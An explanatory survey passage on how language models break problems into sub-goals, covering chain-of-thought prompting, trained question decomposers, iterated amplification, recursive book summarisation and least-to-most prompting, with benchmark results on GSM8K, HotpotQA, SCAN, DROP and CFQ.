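# How language models came to break problems into plans and sub-goals: from least-to-most and plan-and-solve prompting to trained hierarchical reasoners

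## Plans, sub-goals and what would count as a lasting abstraction

In work on language models, decomposition means replacing one problem with several smaller ones whose answers together give the answer to the first. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In 2022 researchers found that they could get a large model to split up a problem by wording the request in a certain way, and least-to-most prompting was an early method. Much of the work since then has aimed to train models to split up problems without the special wording.

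That training might give a model a lasting abstraction, meaning a reusable unit of problem-solving that it applies to new problems without being told to, or only the habit of writing in a planned format. Which of these it acquires is an open question, and they are hard to tell apart by reading the output because both produce a list of steps.

### How a language model writes

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are often billions of numbers. Training improves the model's next-token predictions by adjusting these numbers to minimize the total of $-\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the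 training text, where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next.

This loop has no separate planning step. Any plan is either in the tokens already written or in the internal calculation that produces the next token.

A prompt is the text that a user supplies to the model. It can contain exemplars, which are worked examples placed before the real question; a prompt with none is a zero-shot prompt. In the simplest case, an exemplar is a question with its answer, and the model continues the pattern. The small change that mattered most, described in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), was to add the reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) named this reasoning chain of thought and showed that sufficiently large models produce their own after seeing a few examples. *A Survey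 of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough, even without exemplars.

Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. In one, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? She got 50 gallons this morning, which brings the total to 200. She therefore sold 176 gallons and earned $616.

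Writing those steps down makes a large difference to accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K training problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out a solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer straight away. This is partly because the model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens allows more calculation, and the model can use each intermediate result once it is written. These benefits don't require a plan, so a jump in accuracy after a model starts writing steps is weak evidence that it has learned to plan.

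### What training adds

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it affects the output only while it is in the input. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts and changes the parameters, so the model keeps what it learns. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 7,500 GSM8K problems with human-written solutions. Scores improved so slowly with size that, by a naive extrapolation, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to score 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

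Two years later small models passed 80%, largely through distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write a large set of GSM8K-style problems with solutions in Python. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2%. The rest of the gain came from a verifier, a second model that scores many candidate solutions so that the best one can be selected. Distillation works, but it also adds to the suspicion about format. The small model is trained to match the larger model's text token by token, so if that text opens with a plan, the small model will learn to open with a plan whether or not it uses it.

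In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model has no example text to copy. It writes many attempts at a problem, a checker compares each final answer with the right one, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so if the model starts to write plans, the most likely reason is that attempts with plans succeeded more often, or that plans happened to appear alongside something else that helped.

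Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by checking only the final answer when they trained their verifiers, and they point out that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. This kind of checking can also penalise correct reasoning when the answer key is wrong, as it is for one of the sample problems printed in their paper. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six; three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, for a total of 22, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds an extra 3 and gets 11, so a checker using that answer key would reward the mistake and mark the correct solution wrong.

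Models trained largely by this method to write a long chain of thought are called reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits systems that generate intermediate steps before answering with significant gains over the previous year, especially in mathematics, coding and science.

### Plans and sub-goals

A sub-goal is a result or state to reach on the way to the final one. In the milk problem, "find how many gallons she sold" is a sub-goal. A plan is an ordered set of sub-goals.

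Some sub-problems form a chain, in which each one needs the answer before it. In Mrs. Lim's problem, you need this morning's milk to work out the total, and the total to work out the gallons sold. Other sub-problems are independent, like the number of sodas bought and the number drunk at Tina's party, which two people could work out at the same time. A mistake in the first step of a chain carries into every later step, while a mistake in an independent part doesn't affect anything else until the results are combined.

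Plans also differ in whether they can change. A fixed plan is complete before the work begins, while a revised plan changes as results come in, which suits tasks such as debugging, where a step can fail or turn up something unexpected. The planner chooses sub-goals and the executor carries them out. They can be two models, or one model that a surrounding program calls twice with different prompts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program the harness.

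In the Stanford lecture notes *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu sets out the trade-off in how often to return to the planner. One policy is to replan whenever the executor finishes a sub-goal, which requires detecting completion correctly. A system that fails to register that a sub-goal is finished can stay stuck on it forever, and one that registers completion too early builds the next step on a state it never reached. The alternative is to replan at fixed intervals. This is robust to such errors, but a long interval delays recovery from a bad sub-goal and a short one means calling the planner often. Liu adds that the executor can't reliably carry out a sub-goal that is too abstract, while a planner that makes sub-goals too detailed has more or less solved the original problem already.

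### Older forms of the idea

Artificial intelligence researchers worked on these problems long before language models. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed the General Problem Solver, a program built on means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind, applied it, and compared again. Hierarchical task networks came later. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, trace them to NOAH, a 1975 planner. Such a planner splits a compound task, such as delivering a box to another town, into simpler tasks until only directly executable actions remain (load the truck, drive, unload). It splits tasks using what *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) calls methods, formal schemas that specify how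 to break up a given task.

The closest ancestor of a lasting abstraction is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined for reinforcement learning in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a sub-routine with three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. $I$ is the set of states in which it may start, the policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a planner can treat "open the door" and "move one finger" as the same kind of choice. The definition isn't tied to a particular task, so the same door-opening routine can be used to fetch the post or leave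 a burning house.

### Why sub-goals help, and who supplies them

Sub-goals reduce the number of sequences a solver has to search. A problem with 12 steps and 10 choices at each has $10^{12}$ possible sequences, and a computer that tries a million a second needs more than eleven days to go through them. If two states that the solution passes through are known, one after step 4 and one after step 8, the computer can instead run three separate four-step searches, each covering $10^4$ sequences. That is 30,000 sequences in all, which take 0.03 seconds. In general, splitting a problem of $n$ steps, with $b$ choices at each, into $k$ equal stretches reduces the number of sequences from $b^n$ to $k \cdot b^{n/k}$, because the counts for separate stretches are added rather than multiplied.

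The same reasoning applies to learning. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, observe that a model in reinforcement learning explores by varying its output one token at a time. If it must get many tokens right before it receives any reward, it may hardly ever receive one. Trying different sub-goals instead would mean searching a far smaller space.

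However, someone must supply the right intermediate states. In hierarchical task networks, the programmer did. Georgievski and Aiello recount how the organisers of a planning competition in 2000 disqualified a planner called SHOP because faults in its hand-written knowledge led it to produce plans that didn't solve the problems. A dispute followed over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating. The same question applies to prompting, because a researcher who writes exemplars showing how to split a certain kind of problem has already done some of the solving.

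A problem may also lack convenient intermediate states. Korf (1985) used the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube as an example. Its goal divides naturally into sub-goals, but every solution method known at the time had to undo sub-goals it had already achieved to reach later ones, so the total search effort is no longer the sum of separate searches. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that a hierarchy can cut an exponential search to a linear one, but describes the proof's assumptions as hard to guarantee in general.

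An exhaustive search can guess sub-goals wrongly many times and still save work. In the 12-step problem, a solver that tries 30,000 sequences for each pair of intermediate states could test 33 million wrong pairs before doing as much work as the plain search. But a language model usually writes one plan and follows it. Even Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled heavily, mostly drew 100 solutions per problem. With so few attempts, success depends almost entirely on the quality of the guesses, and so on whether training has given the model a general way of finding good sub-goals.

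### Two readings and four tests

On one reading of the history since 2022, prompting brought out a rough ability to decompose problems, and training turned it into lasting abstractions, something like options (in the reinforcement-learning sense) that the model built for itself. On a second reading, all of this work is structured prompting. People found prompt layouts that help a model use abilities it already had, and training then moved those layouts into the parameters. The higher scores are consistent with this second reading, but if it is right, the gains will shrink on problems that don't resemble those the layouts were designed for.

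Four tests separate the readings. The examples stay with the milk problem.

| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Does decomposition appear unprompted? | Given only the question, the model first works out this morning's milk. | It does so only after an instruction to make a plan. |
| Is it reused? | "Find the total, then subtract what is left" also turns up in problems about fuel and tickets. | The routine appears for milk and nowhere else. |
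| Does it transfer to longer or recombined problems? | After training on four-step problems, the model chains the same routines through ten steps. | The ten-step plan looks just as neat, and the answers are wrong. |
| Does it causally drive behaviour? | Replace "find the gallons sold" with "find the gallons kept", and the work that follows changes to match. | The work is the same whatever the plan states. |

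The first test, whether a model plans without being prompted, is the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. A model fine-tuned on planned solutions will pass it whether it has learned a lasting abstraction or only the layout of a plan. Reuse is a more demanding test, but it requires a careful definition of "the same routine", since two plans can share all their headings and none of their operations, or the reverse. Transfer to longer problems is probably the hardest to fake, provided that those problems were absent from the training data, which outsiders often can't check for commercial models.

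The fourth test can mislead in both directions. A model conditions on all the text in front of it, so an edited plan may change the work just as any other instruction would. And a model that reaches the right answer despite an inserted faulty sub-goal may have corrected the fault. It is cleaner to swap one valid plan for another and check whether the route changes, or to alter the model's internal activity directly, as Kobayashi and colleagues did when they looked for options inside trained networks. Liu warns that the hierarchy can also collapse when a planner and an executor train together with nothing to determine what the sub-goals mean, because the system can learn to ignore them and act as an ordinary policy with an unused plan attached.

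## Models trained to split tasks before prompting, 2018–2021

Researchers were training models to split up tasks several years before anyone did it by prompting. They wanted to answer questions that need several facts and to supervise work too large for a person to judge as a whole. Nearly all of these systems used separate parts for splitting and solving, which made it easy to see what each sub-goal was for. It also meant that the designers decided in advance what form a plan could take.

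### Questions that need several facts

The usual test for the question-answering systems was HotpotQA, a set of questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the test's standard form, a system receives a question and ten paragraphs, eight of which are irrelevant. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

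Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, built DecompRC, a system that splits a question by cutting a phrase out of it. In the question "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", a model marks the start of the phrase to cut ("the"), its main noun ("player") and its end ("MVP"). A program changes "the" to "which" to make the phrase the first sub-question, "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" It then puts a placeholder where the phrase was to make the second, "Which team does ANS play for?" Another model, trained only on questions that a single paragraph can answer, finds the first answer, Buddy Hield, in one paragraph. The program replaces ANS with his name, and the same model finds the second answer, the Sacramento Kings, in another paragraph.

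The splitting model only selects existing words, so it needs very little training data. Min and colleagues labelled 200 questions of this chained type and 200 that ask for something that meets two conditions. For questions that compare two things, they generated the examples automatically. On a sample of 50 chained questions, sub-questions from a splitter trained on 400 examples gave an F1 of 69.4, compared with 70.8 for sub-questions that people wrote freely.

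DecompRC tries every pattern it has for splitting a question, and a scoring model then picks one by comparing the resulting answers and the paragraphs they came from. When Min and colleagues made the system choose a pattern from the question alone, F1 fell from 70.6 to 63.6. Even with only a few patterns available, the right split was hard to recognise before trying it, which suggests that any system that writes one plan and follows it could have the same difficulty.

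BERT, a pretrained language model that answered the questions without splitting them, scored 67.1. The small gap between it and DecompRC is partly due to the test, since models trained only on single-paragraph questions could solve 3,426 of the 7,405 development questions. The gap was larger when the researchers reversed comparison questions, for instance by changing "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" to "born later". Taking the lower score from each pair, DecompRC got 55.8 and BERT got 19.3, because BERT often gave the same answer to both versions. DecompRC looked up both dates and compared them with a hand-written rule, so much of its advantage here came from the rule rather than from anything the model learned.

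### Collecting more splits, or doing without

Four hundred labels were enough for cutting phrases out of sentences, but not for much else. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, went after the shortage directly. They paid 64 crowdworkers to decompose questions from ten existing datasets about text, images and databases, and released the resulting 83,978 decompositions as a dataset called Break. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering or counting, and can refer to the results of earlier steps. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes:

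1. Return Colorado
2. Return border states of #1
3. Return the number of #2

The workers who wrote Break's decompositions saw only the question, not the text or image that contained the answer. They could use only words from the question, a short list of function words and references to earlier steps. Experts checked 500 of the decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. A model trained on Break did much worse, with only 54% of a sample of its decompositions correct. It split "Where is the youngest teacher from?" into "youngest teacher" and "where is #1", which loses the "from".

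Wolfson and colleagues also tested whether decompositions help on a harder version of HotpotQA, in which the system must search Wikipedia for its own paragraphs. A standard system scored 43.3. It scored 52.4 when they used human-written decompositions to find the paragraphs and had it answer the original question, and 49.3 when they used the trained model's decompositions instead. Running a separate search for each noun phrase in the question scored 41.2, so extra searching alone doesn't explain the gain.

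Using the decomposition to work out the answer step by step was less successful. This approach scored 44.6 with the human-written steps and 37.7 with the model's own, which is below the system that didn't decompose. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the step-by-step system hadn't trained on HotpotQA answers and couldn't carry out some of the 13 operations. Still, the decompositions were more useful for deciding what to look up than for working out the answer.

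Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, trained a splitter with no labelled splits at all. They began with a large pool of simple questions, most of them taken from web pages. For each hard question $q$ they looked for two simple questions, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that resembled it but didn't resemble each other. To do so they turned every question into a vector $\hat{v}$, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar words, and looked for the pair that maximises

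$$\hat{v}_q \cdot \hat{v}_{s_1} + \hat{v}_q \cdot \hat{v}_{s_2} - \hat{v}_{s_1} \cdot \hat{v}_{s_2}$$

Because the pairs found this way are rough, the splitter learns by back-translation, a method from machine translation, instead of copying them. The model generates a hard question from a pair of simple ones, then trains to recover the original pair from that hard question. It does the same in the other direction, and also trains to repair questions with missing or shuffled words. It thus learns what simple and hard questions look like and how to convert between them without seeing a correct split.

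The trained splitter turned the question "Are both Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier from the same country?" into two sub-questions, "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?" and "What country is Pierre Bouvier from?" A model that answered questions from single paragraphs returned one sentence calling Coldplay a British band and another calling Bouvier a Canadian singer. A final model received the original question and paragraphs, along with the sub-questions and these sentences, and answered "No".

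Perez and colleagues measured F1 with three sets of irrelevant paragraphs: the original set, a set other researchers had designed to mislead systems that take shortcuts, and a new set collected in the usual way.

| Sub-questions given to the system | Original paragraphs | Misleading paragraphs | Fresh paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| Simple questions picked at random | 78.4 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
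| Written by the trained splitter | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Written by Min and colleagues' splitter | 79.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

The splitter trained without labels did about as well as the one trained with them. But random questions produced about half of the gain on the misleading paragraphs. This may be because Perez and colleagues replaced the names in retrieved questions with names from the original question where they could, so a random question about Pierre Bouvier could still lead the answerer to a useful sentence about him.

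They also removed parts of the final model's input and retrained it. With the sub-questions but not their answers, it scored 76.9, no better than with neither. With the answer sentences but not the sub-questions, it scored 80.2, as good as with both. The sub-questions therefore helped by determining which sentences the final model read, not by giving it a plan to follow. These systems are decent evidence that splitting a question helps to find facts, but weak evidence that any of the models learned to reason in steps.

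### Work too large to judge whole

The other line of work started from a problem with supervision. To train a model, someone has to say which outputs are good, and for some tasks nobody can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One person can't reliably judge the designs as a whole, but can ask which would cost more, which would serve more people and what might go wrong with each, and then weigh the answers.

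Their method, iterated amplification, has the model being trained answer those smaller questions. Call the model $X$ and the person $H$. Four processes run side by side:

1. $H$ takes a question, puts a series of sub-questions to $X$, and writes a final answer based on the replies.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate $H$'s choice of sub-questions and way of combining the replies.
3. $H'$ and $X$ answer many more questions in the same way, without the person.
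4. $X$ trains to produce those final answers directly, without sub-questions.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can only give good answers to questions that $H$ can handle alone. $X$ learns to answer those questions, which makes it a slightly better assistant. $H$ and $X$ together can then answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns next.

In one of the five test tasks, for example, the model is given a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and must say where an item ends up after, say, 20 applications. This problem is split into two questions, first where the item is after ten applications, and then where an item in that position would be after ten more. If $X$ can already handle ten, the two replies give a correct answer for 20, and $X$ can train on it without anyone having to supply that answer.

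In all five tasks, $X$ learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to decompose a task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, the tasks were all small algorithmic puzzles, and a hand-written program was used in place of a human $H$. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems.

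The finished $X$ answers in one go, without decomposing the question. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't follow the procedure used in training, and may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. It is $H'$ that learns to choose sub-questions. A model can therefore benefit greatly from decomposed problems during training without acquiring a lasting abstraction or a habit of writing plans.

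### Summarising books

Three years later, OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) tried a related idea on a task that people actually do. The paper presents the project as a test of ways to supervise AI on tasks whose results people find hard to evaluate. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, which took the project's paid labellers more than 12 hours on average.

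*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) summarises whole books using a tree of summaries. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. The program then joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time for the model to summarise, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. Most books need three rounds of combining. The model also sees its summaries of earlier parts of the book, which give it context for later passages.

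Human feedback was used to train the summarising, not the splitting. Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries and chose the better one. A reward model was trained to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. Labellers judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it in the tree, which might be a page of the novel or a dozen shorter summaries. Each judgement took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

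For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were well below scores for the individual steps, because mistakes in the lower-level summaries carry over into the summaries built from them.

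Wu and colleagues found that a version of their model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first round of combining did about as well on whole books as a version trained on every level of the tree. The skill transferred to longer problems, but the model didn't have to identify where it applied, because the program called the model at each level with input in the same format.

The tree structure also deprived the model of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue that matters 300 pages later, or a resentment that builds through many small remarks, may be left out of the first round of summaries, and later rounds can't recover it.

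### Why prompting took over

All of these systems could split tasks only in ways that someone had specified in advance. Wu and colleagues' program divided books by length, regardless of plot. Perez and colleagues' splitter always wrote two sub-questions, both before either was answered, so the second couldn't use the answer to the first. DecompRC failed on "What country is the Selun located in?" Answering it takes two steps, because one paragraph places the Selun in the canton of St. Gallen and another places St. Gallen in Switzerland, but the question contains no phrase that DecompRC could cut out to make a sub-question. Changing how a system split tasks meant designing a new scheme and usually collecting new data. The book project used on the order of 100,000 human-written summaries and comparisons, which were useful only for summarising.

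Few-shot prompting, in which a large model is shown a few exemplars but not trained on the task, made most of that work unnecessary. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) note that their method, unlike Perez and colleagues', needs no training and that its sub-questions can build on earlier answers. On SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, they got at least 99% right with eight exemplars of how to split a command and 14 of how to translate one. The specialised systems that had already solved SCAN were trained on more than 15,000 examples.

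Prompting, including later methods such as self-ask and decomposed prompting, probably displaced trained splitters mainly because writing a prompt takes far less work than building a dataset like Break. Each new kind of problem still needs its own prompt, since Zhou and colleagues report that exemplars about math problems don't help a model break down a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Prompting also gave researchers an easy way to produce worked decompositions, which they soon used to train smaller models.

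## Least-to-most prompting and other prompted decomposition, 2022–2023

Chain-of-thought prompting works best when the new problem is about as hard as the exemplars. Accuracy tends to drop sharply when the new problem is harder, for instance when it takes six steps and the exemplars take two. Zhou and colleagues at Google designed least-to-most prompting in May 2022 to deal with this. They borrowed the name from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts.

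Least-to-most prompting has two stages, and the same model carries out both without additional training. In the decomposition stage, the prompt contains examples of problems split into sub-problems, followed by the new problem, which the model splits in the same way. In the solving stage, a program gives the model the sub-problems one at a time, roughly from easiest to hardest, and adds each answer to the prompt before presenting the next one. The final sub-problem is usually the original problem.

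### The last-letter task

In the last-letter task, the model has to join the last letters of a list of words, so "think, machine" becomes "ke". The decomposition exemplar turns "think, machine, learning" into a series of growing lists: "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. The solving prompt has two exemplars, which run roughly as follows:

- "Think" ends in "k" and "machine" ends in "e", so "think, machine" gives "ke".
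- "Think, machine" gives "ke" and "learning" ends in "g", so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg".

The list "worm, jackson, widow, car" then takes four calls to the model.

| Call | What the program sends | What the model works out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decomposition exemplar and the full list | The growing lists, up to all four words |
| 2 | The two solving exemplars and "worm, jackson" | "m" and "n" make "mn" |
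| 3 | The same text with the last answer added, and "worm, jackson, widow" | "mn" and "w" make "mnw" |
| 4 | The same text with both answers added, and the full list | "mnw" and "r" make "mnwr" |

The "ke" exemplar is a base case, a problem small enough to solve outright. The "keg" exemplar is a recursive step, which builds the answer for a longer list from the answer for a list one word shorter. Together they form a complete procedure for lists of any length. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues wrote a chain-of-thought prompt that used the same two lists but worked out "keg" from scratch, so nothing in it suggested reusing the answer for "ke".

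They tried both prompts on 500 random lists of each length, using code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned on computer code. The table gives the percentage of lists the model got right.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

A list of $n$ words needs $n-1$ joins. If each join succeeds with probability $p$, the model gets the whole list right with probability $p^{\,n-1}$. The least-to-most scores imply a $p$ of 98.0% for four words and 97.3% for twelve. Each join hardly became harder as the lists grew, so the score fell mainly because there were more joins. The same calculation for chain of thought gives 94.4% and 90.1%, so its joins did get harder with length. The failures that Zhou and colleagues print suggest why. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn",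 the chain-of-thought model correctly found "n", "e", "s" and "n", but joined them as "ness". It had to join all the letters at once, whereas least-to-most adds one letter at a time.

Least-to-most prompting's advantage doesn't come from a longer prompt. On twelve-word lists, chain of thought scored 38.4% with eight exemplars and 573 tokens, about half what least-to-most prompting scored with two exemplars and 123 tokens. The results also depend heavily on the model. With a four-exemplar least-to-most prompt, the earlier code-davinci-001 solved 19.6% of four-word lists and 0.1% of twelve-word lists.

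### SCAN and its length split

The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark that *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced to test whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each translates into a sequence drawn from six possible actions. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and then jumping, four times. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one translated 99.8% of the rest correctly.

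They also made a length split, which trains a network on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tests it on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. Every word in the test commands also appears in training, and a person who knew what the words meant would have little trouble. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right.

Zhou and colleagues' decomposition prompt for SCAN breaks a command such as "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates these in order, with its earlier translations in the prompt, and then translates the whole command. This method scored 99.7% on the length split. Exemplars with no reasoning scored 16.7%. Chain of thought, with the same 14 translation exemplars but no decomposition, scored 16.2%, so the eight decomposition exemplars account for nearly all of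 the difference.

One of the eight decomposition exemplars, "look around right thrice and walk", needs 25 actions, so it belongs to the length split's test set. It shows the model how to split "around left" or "around right" followed by "thrice", a pattern that takes 24 actions by itself and so never occurs in training. The length split is hard partly because of this pattern. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of test commands contain it.

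The result is still meaningful, because the exemplar shows only how to split the command, not its actions, and no translation exemplar combines "around" with "thrice". The model had to work out the combination itself, and it nearly always did. In all 13 of its failures, it split the command correctly. Seven times it read "after" as "and", which puts the actions in the wrong order, and six times it misapplied "twice" or "thrice", for instance by repeating a pair of actions nine times instead of twelve. But the networks that scored 20.8% saw no demonstration of the missing pattern, and they had to write out every action, while the prompted model could write a short formula such as `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3` for a script to expand.

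Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) also questioned SCAN itself, arguing in *Jump to better conclusions* that it doesn't always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on their reversed version of the task, which required recovering the command from the actions.

### Arithmetic and reading

Math word problems are a harder test of decomposition because no single rule splits all of them. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues combined the two stages in one prompt with one exemplar. In the exemplar, Elsa has five apples and Anna has two more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The solution lists two sub-questions, how many Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them. The chain-of-thought prompt contains the same solution without the list of sub-questions. The figures below are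 percentages of problems solved correctly.

| Steps in the expected solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68 | 74.53 |
| 3 | 67.29 | 68.91 |
| 4 | 59.39 | 59.73 |
| 5 or more | 39.07 | 45.23 |
| All problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |

Writing out sub-questions helped on the longest problems and slightly hurt on the shortest. The exemplar takes two steps, so this fits the claim that least-to-most prompting helps when a problem is harder than the exemplars. It also suggests a simpler remedy, harder exemplars. Zhou and colleagues tried this, giving both methods four longer worked solutions and least-to-most seven further exemplars of decomposition. Chain of thought rose to 68.61% and least-to-most to 68.01%, so least-to-most lost its advantage. They attribute this to most test problems no longer needing more steps than the exemplars.

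Least-to-most prompting did better than chain of thought on DROP, a collection of questions that require counting, comparing or doing arithmetic with facts from a paragraph. Many of the paragraphs describe football games. On questions with numerical answers, least-to-most prompting scored 73.42% for football paragraphs, compared with 59.56% for chain of thought, and 82.45% for the others, compared with 74.77%. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because most DROP questions are trivial to split. For example, to find what percentage of a town's residents did not report two or more races, a model can find the percentage who did and subtract it from 100.

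The model split that question correctly but answered a sub-question wrong. The paragraph gives 2.18% for people of two or more races, but the model added the 3.64% from a neighbouring category and subtracted the total, 5.82%. In a sample of 20 failures, 13 involved, like this one, a wrong answer to a sub-question, four were bad splits, and three were errors in the answer key.

### Who did the abstracting

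The gains tended to be larger where the researchers had done more of the splitting beforehand. In the last-letter task, one rule splits every list, and the exemplar shows that rule explicitly. For SCAN, people who knew the grammar wrote a few exemplars meant to cover all of it. For DROP, the researchers wrote one set of prompts for football paragraphs and another for everything else. On GSM8K, where each problem needs its own split, the gain was small at first and later disappeared.

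Zhou and colleagues attribute the exceptional results on last-letter concatenation and SCAN to the ease of splitting those problems, and report that decomposition prompts transfer poorly between domains. When they wrote decompositions by hand for the GSM8K problems that least-to-most prompting had failed to solve, the model solved nearly all of them. In their view, breaking a problem into solvable parts essentially solves it. The DROP errors show that this is a slight overstatement, but on GSM8K the model could mostly do the steps and had trouble choosing them.

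The model arguably deserves more credit, because it inferred a procedure from two examples without being told in words that the "keg" exemplar was a recursive step. It then applied the procedure to lists four times as long as any in the prompt, which code-davinci-001 mostly couldn't do with similar examples. That is a kind of abstraction, and it transfers to longer problems. But the procedure came from the people who wrote the prompt, and the model loses it without the prompt, so the abstraction doesn't last.

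Extending the method to ordinary sentences took even more human work. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, applied it to CFQ, a test in which a model translates questions such as "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed" into database queries. The recipe for SCAN breaks down here for three reasons:

- Splitting a sentence like this requires a grammatical analysis of its clauses and phrases.
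- The queries use more than 50 types and relations from the database, too many to demonstrate in one prompt.
- The translation of a phrase depends on its surroundings. "A art director" becomes a relation between a person and a film in one question, and a description of a person in another.

Their solution, dynamic least-to-most prompting, begins by prompting the model in several steps to parse the sentence into a tree, picking out clauses first, then noun phrases, then verb phrases. A program compares this tree with those of 1,000 training examples and selects between 4 and 35 exemplars that together cover as much of the tree as possible. The program also uses the tree to produce simpler questions, each a complete sentence so that every phrase keeps some context. The model translates these from easiest to hardest, ending with the original sentence.

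Dynamic least-to-most prompting got 95.0% of CFQ right, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which was trained on the full set of nearly 96,000 examples. On COGS, a similar test with a different output format, it scored 99.2%, about level with the best trained systems. Decomposition accounts for only part of this performance. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, ordinary exemplars chosen for their shared words scored 80.8% and chain of thought scored 87.2%, each using a vote among 16 outputs. Dynamic least-to-most scored 94.4% with a single output, making fewer than half as many errors as chain of thought.

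Drozdov and colleagues designed the parsing steps and wrote the rules for matching trees. They also gave 52 database properties readable names and, for COGS, hand-picked 89 exemplars to cover different types of verb. The model could carry out a sophisticated decomposition, but the researchers took the plan for it from linguistics.

### Asking one question at a time

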